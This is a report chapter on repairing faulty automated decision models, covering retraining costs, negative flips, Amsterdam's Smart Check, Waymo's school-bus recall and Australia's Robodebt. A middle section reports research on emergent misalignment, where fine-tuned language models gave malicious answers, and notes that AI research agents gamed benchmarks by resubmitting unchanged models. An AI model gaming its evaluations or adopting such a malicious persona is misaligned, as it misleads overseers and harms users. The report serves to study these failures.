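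Fine-tuning on corrected examples continues training the model from its current weights, using material such as old files whose outcomes the agency has corrected. It is the cheapest kind of retraining. However, the faulty files have already shaped the weights, and the new examples counteract their effect without removing it. Developers often mix in some ordinary files so that the model doesn't get worse at handling them.

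Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. If the fault entered at a late stage, the developer can go back to the last checkpoint before it, correct the data or the reward, and repeat the training from there. Xiao and Aranguri did this when they repeated OLMo 2's preference training with different response pairs. The method removes everything the model learned from the faulty stage, but it works only if the developer kept both the checkpoint and the later data.

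Training from scratch means starting again from random weights. Doing this without a given example is the surest way to remove all trace of it, whenever it appeared in the original training.

Suppose a model trains on 10 million examples in order, and the faulty batch comes after the first 8 million. Fine-tuning on 5,000 corrected examples takes about 0.05% of the original computing time, retraining from a checkpoint saved just before the faulty batch takes 20%, and retraining from scratch takes 100%. Retraining a small scoring model from scratch is quick, so an agency has little reason to do anything else.

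None of this helps if the new data teach the model the same mistake, as the hospital records would have done with asthma.

### Limiting how much to redo

A developer who expects to remove data later can use SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which divides the data into separate groups, or shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every new case. Each file influences only one model, so removing a file means retraining only that model.

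Suppose an agency splits 100,000 files into 10 shards. Removing one file then takes about a tenth of the full training. The developer can reduce this further by dividing each shard into slices and adding them one at a time, saving a checkpoint after each. With five slices, the shard's model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on up to all five, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of work. If the unwanted file is in slice 4, the developer reloads the checkpoint from before that slice and repeats the last two steps. This takes 9 of the shard's 15 units, or 6% of the work of training the whole system.

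The saving shrinks quickly when there are many files to remove. If K files are scattered at random over S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × [1 − (1 − 1 ÷ S)ᴷ]

With 10 shards and 20 files, this comes to 8.8 shards, nearly the whole system. The agency could put all the files from one office in the same shard, so that an office with bad records would affect only one model. But that model would be trained on little data from the rest of the country.

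SISA also disadvantages people in small groups. If the files include 200 people with some rare circumstance, each of the 10 models learns from only about 20 of them. Nor does SISA correct a fault that is spread throughout the files. If officials everywhere were slightly quicker to check people with foreign surnames, all 10 models would learn to do the same, and combining their votes would not correct the bias.

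### Repairs that break other decisions

Suppose an agency tests its old model and a retrained one on the same 10,000 cases. The old model gets 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 800 wrong, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If the two models have 500 errors in common, the cases divide like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 |

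The update repairs 500 cases and breaks 300. These 300 are negative flips, and the negative flip rate is

cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases = 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%

The agency can't calculate the number of negative flips from the two accuracy figures. That number could be anywhere from 0, if the old model also made all 800 of the new model's errors, to 800, if the old model made none of them. The agency can find out only by comparing the two models case by case.

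The average improvement doesn't help the 300 people whom the retrained model newly gets wrong. Some of them may have received a benefit for years under the old model, which judged them correctly, and their circumstances haven't changed. The type of error also matters. If the retrained model catches 500 frauds that the old one missed but wrongly suspends 300 payments, the agency may reasonably prefer the old model, even though it is less accurate.

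Developers can train a model to avoid negative flips by adding a penalty to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × change in score on the cases that the old model got right

A higher penalty weight λ keeps the new model closer to the old one on cases the old model got right. But a case counts as right if the old model's output matched the recorded outcome. If officials wrongly recorded some people with foreign surnames as fraudulent and the old model also flagged them, those cases count as right, and the penalty helps preserve the fault that retraining was supposed to remove.

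### Why equally accurate models disagree

Some decisions change after retraining for reasons unrelated to the correction. A developer who trains a neural network twice on the same files, with different starting weights or a different order of examples, may get two versions that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. For example, if two models make yes-or-no decisions about the same 10,000 people, and each gets 1,000 wrong but they share only 500 of those errors, they disagree about 1,000 people.

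One reason is that several models often fit the data equally well. Suppose an agency records both late forms and late replies to letters, and the two numbers are the same for nearly everyone. A model can give 2 points for each late form and ignore late replies, or do the opposite, with almost no difference in accuracy. But a claimant with three late forms and no late replies gets 6 points from one model and none from the other. The training files contain too few people like her to show which model is better, so results for people with unusual combinations of facts depend more on which model the training happens to produce.

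Some people score close to the threshold for being flagged. Suppose one woman's score averages 0.72 over many retrainings, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the threshold is 0.70 and her scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the retrained models flag her. Someone with an average of 0.90 and the same standard deviation is almost certain to be flagged each time.

To learn what a correction did, a developer should also retrain the model without it, using a new random seed. If that alone produces 250 negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) and the corrected version produces 300, most of the 300 probably come from retraining itself. Averaging the scores of several retrained models reduces this randomness. An agency using the model can also choose among equally accurate versions, since one may wrongly flag fewer people in a group that the old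 model treated badly.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a biased welfare model by retraining it and, unusually, let outsiders examine the result. The model, Smart Check, was meant to decide which welfare applications an investigator should look into. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

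The city chose a readable model of the same general kind as the newer pneumonia model. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender or nationality. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age too, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the whole experiment.

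The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points to two weaknesses in these data. Caseworkers had used their own judgement to label cases "investigation-worthy", so the labels could contain their biases. And more than 50% of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

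In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

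How large the bias looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All flags ÷ all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags ÷ all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure. The city chose to equalise the third to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice rules out equality on the fourth, because 53% of the Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, against 40% of the others (the third row divided by the fourth). If retraining had cut the non-Dutch figure in the third row to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged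 (13.7 ÷ 40.3), against 26% for a Dutch one. The 53% and 40% come from human judgements about who deserved investigation, so they may not reflect a real difference between the groups.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, which means that it made some files count more than others in the loss. In a common version of this technique, each file's weight is the number of such files one would expect if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose there are 100 files, half of them investigation-worthy:

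| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Western applicants | 26 files, weight 30 ÷ 26 = 1.15 | 34 files, weight 30 ÷ 34 = 0.88 |
| 40 non-Western applicants | 24 files, weight 20 ÷ 24 = 0.83 | 16 files, weight 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model gains less from input variables that only stand in for nationality. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

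In the city's tests, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the reweighting left them even worse off. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that was fair to migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain districts.

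During the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, while staff still checked each flag and made the final decision. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both patterns were the reverse of the first bias. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

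The city's account is more favorable. The project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Neither conclusion about performance is very secure. Lighthouse Reports had detailed results for each group, but the city ran the analyses and couldn't fully reproduce some of its own figures. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison on the same applications.

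The evidence on bias can fairly be called inconclusive if the numbers were small. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap of 18 or more about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be much harder to attribute to chance.

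The retrained model flagged too many people because half the people in its training files deserved investigation, a larger share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants. Running the original model on the pilot's applications would help distinguish between these explanations, if staff also reviewed the people flagged only by the original model.

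Some of the team wanted another year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use but still includes the favourable claims from before the pilot.

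Smart Check was readable, had only 15 inputs and received more scrutiny than most public systems. Its separate curves could show how each variable affected a score, but not whether the variables together disadvantaged a group that wasn't named in the data. The city could detect that only by comparing outcomes, and a comparison that looked good before the pilot did not hold during the pilot. Stopping was defensible because the city had made the absence of discrimination a condition of continuing. Whether applicants benefited is less clear, since nobody has shown that the caseworkers treat them more fairly.

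### A little training can spread a long way

A small amount of fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour on subjects that the new examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples per subject. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions and had another model judge whether the answers were malicious, illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on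 correct advice showed no such change. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, and it is also harder to spot by reading the training examples.

The researchers compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning and found one, which they named "toxic persona", that normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that the original model had learned to imitate many kinds of character. On this account, fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because doing so reduces the loss, and the model then also gives bad advice on other subjects, such as banks.

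Training on a mix of right and wrong answers caused mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, even though the model's answers to the test questions still looked fine.

Further fine-tuning can also undo misalignment that earlier fine-tuning caused. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples lowered its rate of misaligned answers to 0%. A similar amount of training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to the code that had caused the problem.

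However, the model that recovered through health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one that recovered through secure code. The unrelated examples had suppressed the general misbehaviour better than the specific fault. An agency could get the same result when retraining a model that gives claimants rude answers and wrongly flags too many of those with foreign surnames. A few hundred polite, correct examples might cure the rudeness, which people notice, but leave the bias. Even on the broader tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

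The reversal was probably also easier than most. The researchers had created the fault themselves with a short round of fine-tuning and could measure it with a fixed list of questions. They say their result doesn't mean light fine-tuning can cure every kind of misalignment. In a separate experiment, an internal model without safety training tended to suggest suicide to users, and fine-tuning it on harmless answers written by people made this tendency worse.

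### Automated researchers and ten known faults

Since retraining has unpredictable effects, developers may have to try many versions. Anthropic has tested whether AI systems can do this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. In a larger study published in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain small open models that showed one of ten faults, including deception, social bias, invented facts and privacy violations.

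For each fault, five copies of Claude read the research literature, proposed methods and trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time on one chip. They saw each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training examples, so the model usually learned from its own answers.

The researchers measured each fault with three to five public benchmarks. As in the tests on biased biographies, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, but here the target on each benchmark was a perfect score. They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 43%, while an ordinary average would be 50%. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.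 The geometric mean therefore penalizes methods that succeed on only one kind of question.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, so a "mitigated" fault may be only modestly improved or almost cured. The leading method for each fault also beat the original model on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The selected methods did better on almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

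To check for side effects, the researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if, on any of these tests, the 95% confidence interval for the retrained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original model's score. This rule catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. On a test with 1,000 questions, the interval around a score of 70% runs from about 67.2% to 72.8%, and the interval around 65% runs from about 62.0% to 68.0%. These intervals overlap, so a model that fell from 70% to 65% would pass. Checking total scores also doesn't count negative flips, and the researchers acknowledge that a method could damage abilities they didn't measure.

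The researchers also checked for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would raise its score. One such resubmission reached the top three for the fault it was meant to correct, but none is among the methods the study reports. Human developers who retrain a model many times and keep the best result face the same temptation, even when they don't intend to cheat.

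In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. It had to reduce all ten faults at once, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of around 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement for so little data, but Claude had been trying to score well on the same type of audit used for the comparison. The released model's training also had to serve many purposes besides correcting these ten faults.

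Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that automated research of this kind will produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues answer that their task is safer than most because they judge methods by fixed benchmarks rather than human impressions. That is a good answer for faults that people already know how to measure, but benchmarks would not have helped with the pneumonia network's treatment of chest pain, because nobody knew to test for it. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, so a developer would have to test for the old faults again after every later update.

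### Choosing a correction

The order of fixes often matters as much as the choice of fix. An agency that finds its model treats foreign surnames as a sign of risk can suspend the flags today, before it knows the cause. If matched files show that the surname alone changes the score, the developer can try editing the model's weights. If the same bias appears with birthplaces, languages and bank details, or if experiments trace it to biased labels, the developer will have to correct the labels and retrain, and the patch should stay in place until the new model has passed its tests. Retraining a small scoring model may take less time than debating the alternatives, but testing it takes as long as testing a larger one.

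| | Patch | Weight edit | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the fault | A stage outside the model, or cases that a written condition can pick out | One misleading cue that the developer can isolate with matched files | A tendency that runs through many kinds of case, or a faulty label, data source or reward |
| Urgency | Harm is happening now and people need protection within hours or days | A patch can protect people while the developer tries edits at several layers | A patch or human review can hold for as long as training and testing take |
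| Evidence of cause | It is enough to know which decisions are wrong | Changing the cue changes the decision when everything else stays the same | Trial retraining without the suspected data or reward reduces the fault, and a random removal of the same size doesn't |
| Cost of new errors | Suitable when new errors would be serious, if staff can review the cases that the patch affects | Suitable when the developer can test similar and unusual cases and restore the old weights | Suitable when the developer can count negative flips by group and keep the old model until the new one passes |

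## Checking the correction and reopening past decisions

A corrected model has to pass its tests before it replaces the patch. Running the quickest tests first makes sense, because a correction that fails on the case that prompted it needs no further testing. Even a correction that passes every test changes only future decisions, so the agency also has to go back to the people whose cases the old model decided wrongly.

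### The checks, in order

Suppose a developer has retrained the benefit model that added 0.08 to the score of anyone with a foreign surname. The developer first reruns the original case, the woman who scored 0.74 against a threshold of 0.70, using the stored inputs. If the model flags her again, the correction has failed. It may also have failed if she now scores 0.69. If the same file with a different surname scores 0.62, the surname still adds 0.07, and she falls below the threshold only because something else has lowered her score.

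The developer then tests the model on close variants, such as other foreign surnames, or a common local surname with a foreign birthplace. These must be variants the developer did not use to make the correction. When a correction fails here, it is usually because the model has learned to ignore only the surnames in the corrected examples and still reacts to others as before.

The developer next tests the old and new models on cases that the fault should not have affected. Comparing the results case by case, the developer counts the negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In this example, the most likely new error is missing people who really have moved away.

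The agency should also calculate the rate of wrong flags in each group, including groups that have not complained. A correction can lower the overall rate and still make things worse for one group, as Amsterdam's reweighting did for full-time parents.

The agency should release the model only after that, and at first for a small share of claims. Beforehand, it should write down what result will stop the release, and it should keep the old version and the patch ready to switch back on. If testing suggests about 50 wrong flags per 1,000 honest claims, with a standard deviation of 7, the agency might stop at 71. Nobody complains when the model misses a fraud, so staff also need to check a random sample of unflagged claims. Switching back can also fail, for example if the new software stores records in a format that the old version can't read, so the agency should test the switch before it needs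 it.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the corrected model still fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that n independent test cases reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean trials are enough to conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agency with 100,000 claims could still have as many as 1,000 failures. To conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs 3,000 clean trials.

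The bound applies to each group separately. If only 30 of the 300 test cases involve people with foreign surnames, the failure rate among them could be almost 10%.

Near-duplicates weaken the claim further because they aren't independent. A developer might make 300 tests by taking 30 files and trying each with ten surnames. If a file that passes with one surname nearly always passes with the others, the developer has learned little more than 30 tests would have shown. A common approximation is

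effective number of tests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of versions of each file and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Variants are still a good way to find a failure, but a poor way to measure how often failures happen.

Rare faults are especially hard to test for. If a fault appears once in 1,000 cases, an uncorrected model has a 74% chance of passing 300 independent trials.

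### Waymo's vehicles and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly broke this rule. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the violations to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the vehicles predicted what other road users would do. The vehicles already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a vehicle that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the vehicle drove on. Tests on supposedly unrelated cases are meant to catch this kind of damage, in which a change to one component spoils the effect of another.

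The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that prompted it, in which a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped and then drove around a school bus near children who were getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The correction stopped the vehicles from prioritizing keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems. All of them already had the new software, so the recall required no further work. Waymo knew of no collisions and had linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

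The Austin school district's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 violations by Waymo since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when pupils travel, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

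Those five violations are better evidence that Waymo gave its assurance too early than that the correction failed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations to 14 November or earlier, when some vehicles did not yet have the new software. Later violations are harder to explain this way. The district reported another on 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by the middle of January.

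One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a vehicle stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, but November's correction, as Waymo describes it, could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person. A developer who reran only the September incidents would have missed this problem, because it arose at another stage of the decision.

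On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. This timing is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

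The correction might have helped even if a large majority of the incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the correction, and almost a year has passed since. If there had been 20 incidents before and 25 after, most would have come after the correction, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to about 2. To judge the correction, NHTSA needs to know how many times the vehicles met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the software version in use at each incident and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version.

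Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but far fewer school buses run in summer, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. For example, Waymo received no citation for the first event it traced to the fault.

### Approving changes in advance

Waymo chose its own tests for the correction, and NHTSA began to examine the result afterwards. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can settle some of these questions beforehand. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without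 applying again.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides a plan for changing a device into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update, including the results the new version must achieve. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The device's intended use must stay the same.

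Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for signs of pneumonia in X-rays. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new scanner if the new version detects at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of test images and does no worse than the current version in any age group. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as using the software to decide who needs intensive care, would need a new application.

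Such a plan can make repairs much faster, which matters when the existing version is harming patients. It also stops the manufacturer from seeing the results and then choosing whichever test makes a new version look best. This would have been useful in Amsterdam, where the verdict on the retrained model depended heavily on which measure was used.

However, a plan can include only the tests people think of. A plan would have caught Waymo's August fault only if its tests had included vehicles waiting behind or beside school buses. The regulator also relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly, since it doesn't review each update before release. And if a plan lets each version do one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by five points over five updates without breaking any limit, so the manufacturer should also compare each version with the original.

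### Finding the people affected

When the developer installs a corrected model, the old model's decisions stay in force. The woman's payments remain suspended, and any debt the agency recorded against her stays on her file. Her case may even be labeled as fraud in the next set of training data. The agency has to change each of these records separately.

An agency should first pause debt collection and any other penalties based on the suspect decisions, to keep the harm from growing. It then has to determine when the faulty version was in use, relying on installation logs instead of announcements. Waymo's correction took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and an agency with many offices could have a similar delay.

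Running the old and corrected models on the stored inputs of everyone judged in that period is a better way to find the people affected than relying on complaints, because many people never learn that a model played a part in their case. Suppose the old model flagged 6,500 of 100,000 claims, and the corrected one clears 800 of them and flags 200 others. The 800 are the most urgent cases, but the other 5,700 flags have not been proved right. If three quarters of flags are wrong even when the model works as intended, most of the people behind those 5,700 are probably honest too. If the agency suspended payments because of a flag alone, an official needs to look at all 6,500 cases.

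The agency should treat each of the 200 new flags as, at most, a reason for an ordinary check, not as grounds for punishment. Some will be new only because of chance variation between the two training runs, and the people flagged had no part in the original mistake. The search should also cover people who gave up a claim after the agency asked for more documents, since they may have no formal decision to reopen.

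### Rerunning, rehearing and reversing

Rerunning the decision is enough if the fault was mechanical and a written rule determines the right answer. For example, if the agency counted one month's wages twice, it can correct the total and recalculate the benefit. A person has to rehear the case if the decision involved judgement or if the score may have influenced an official. The person rehearing it should be new to the case, should not see the old score, and should decide on the facts as they stood at the time. The agency can cancel penalties in bulk where the error is clear, but it should not confirm a penalty without considering the individual case.

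The agency should write to everyone on the list, including those whose result stays the same, because they may want to dispute it. The letter should state which decision the fault affected, what went wrong, what the agency has changed and how to challenge the new result. Ideally, people shouldn't have to apply for a correction. Those most harmed by a suspended benefit may have moved, so the agency will need to try more than their last known address.

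To reverse a decision, the agency has to correct its own database, pay what it withheld, cancel debts, refund fees, and tell any other agency or credit bureau that received the false information. Repayments after Robodebt and MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud system, followed years of dispute. Some consequences, such as an eviction, can't be undone, so the agency can at most offer compensation. It should also correct the labels on the old files, because retraining the model on them may otherwise bring the fault back.

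If the old model no longer exists, the agency's options depend on what else it kept:

| Surviving records | How to reopen the cases |
|---|---|
| Inputs and old scores | Run the corrected model on the inputs and compare its scores with the old ones |
| Inputs and decisions, but no scores | Rehear every unfavourable decision that the fault could have affected |
| Decisions only | Collect the documents again and rehear every unfavourable decision from the period |

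A developer could try to rebuild the old model from its training data. But two models trained on the same data can produce different decisions about the same person, so the copy can't establish what the original did in a particular case. It may still help estimate how many decisions were affected. If the copy suggests that the fault affected about 8% of 4,000 unfavourable decisions, the agency can expect around 320 wrong ones but can't tell which they are, so it has to reopen all 4,000. If documents are missing too, it is usually fairest to decide in the person's favour, because the agency was responsible for keeping the evidence.

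## Who answered for three failures in public benefits

An agency will pause debts and reopen old cases only after someone in charge accepts that the system was wrong. In three well-known failures, this took years. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe, Michigan's MiDAS system accused unemployed people of fraud, and the Dutch tax administration drove parents into debt over childcare benefits. Only the Dutch case involved a learned model. The other two systems ran largely on written rules, so their failures can't have lasted because neural networks are hard to interpret.

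### How averaging creates a false debt

Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, compared the income people had declared to the benefits agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Australian law bases each benefit payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, but employers reported one total for a period of work, often the whole financial year. If the recipient didn't explain the difference, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

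Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. (These rates are invented.) A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly claims $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the software calculates:

averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 per fortnight

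benefit due at that income: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 75

debt: 13 × (500 − 75) = 5,525

With the scheme's 10% penalty, the agency demands $6,077.50 from someone who owes nothing. The calculation would have been right if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, but people who receive benefits for part of a year often need them because their work is irregular.

LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* quotes the official inquiry as saying that the agency had used averaging before Robodebt, but seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's overview, describes the change. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest discrepancies, and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years,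 with as little staff involvement as possible. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

In the pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the agency, so it could have expected to average the incomes of most of the others. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The software also had ordinary bugs that sometimes deleted income people had declared and counted some earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match. Fixing these bugs would not have prevented the bill sent to the woman in the example.

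### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers identified the fault before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had proposed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging.

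By late 2016 the scheme was sending 20,000 notices a week, and newspapers were soon running many stories about people whose debts were plainly wrong. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, explained the averaging error to the minister in December. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he warned about the averaging in 2017 and could hardly believe the government was doing it.

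The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme that year. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he asked about earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He examined the software's rules and reported that they accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

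Some members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals cancelled debts because an average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income, so the patch covered only the people who had appealed. Other recipients had little chance of learning about these decisions because the tribunal didn't publish them.

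In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on the advice. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion in September 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

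### Refunds, settlements and sanctions

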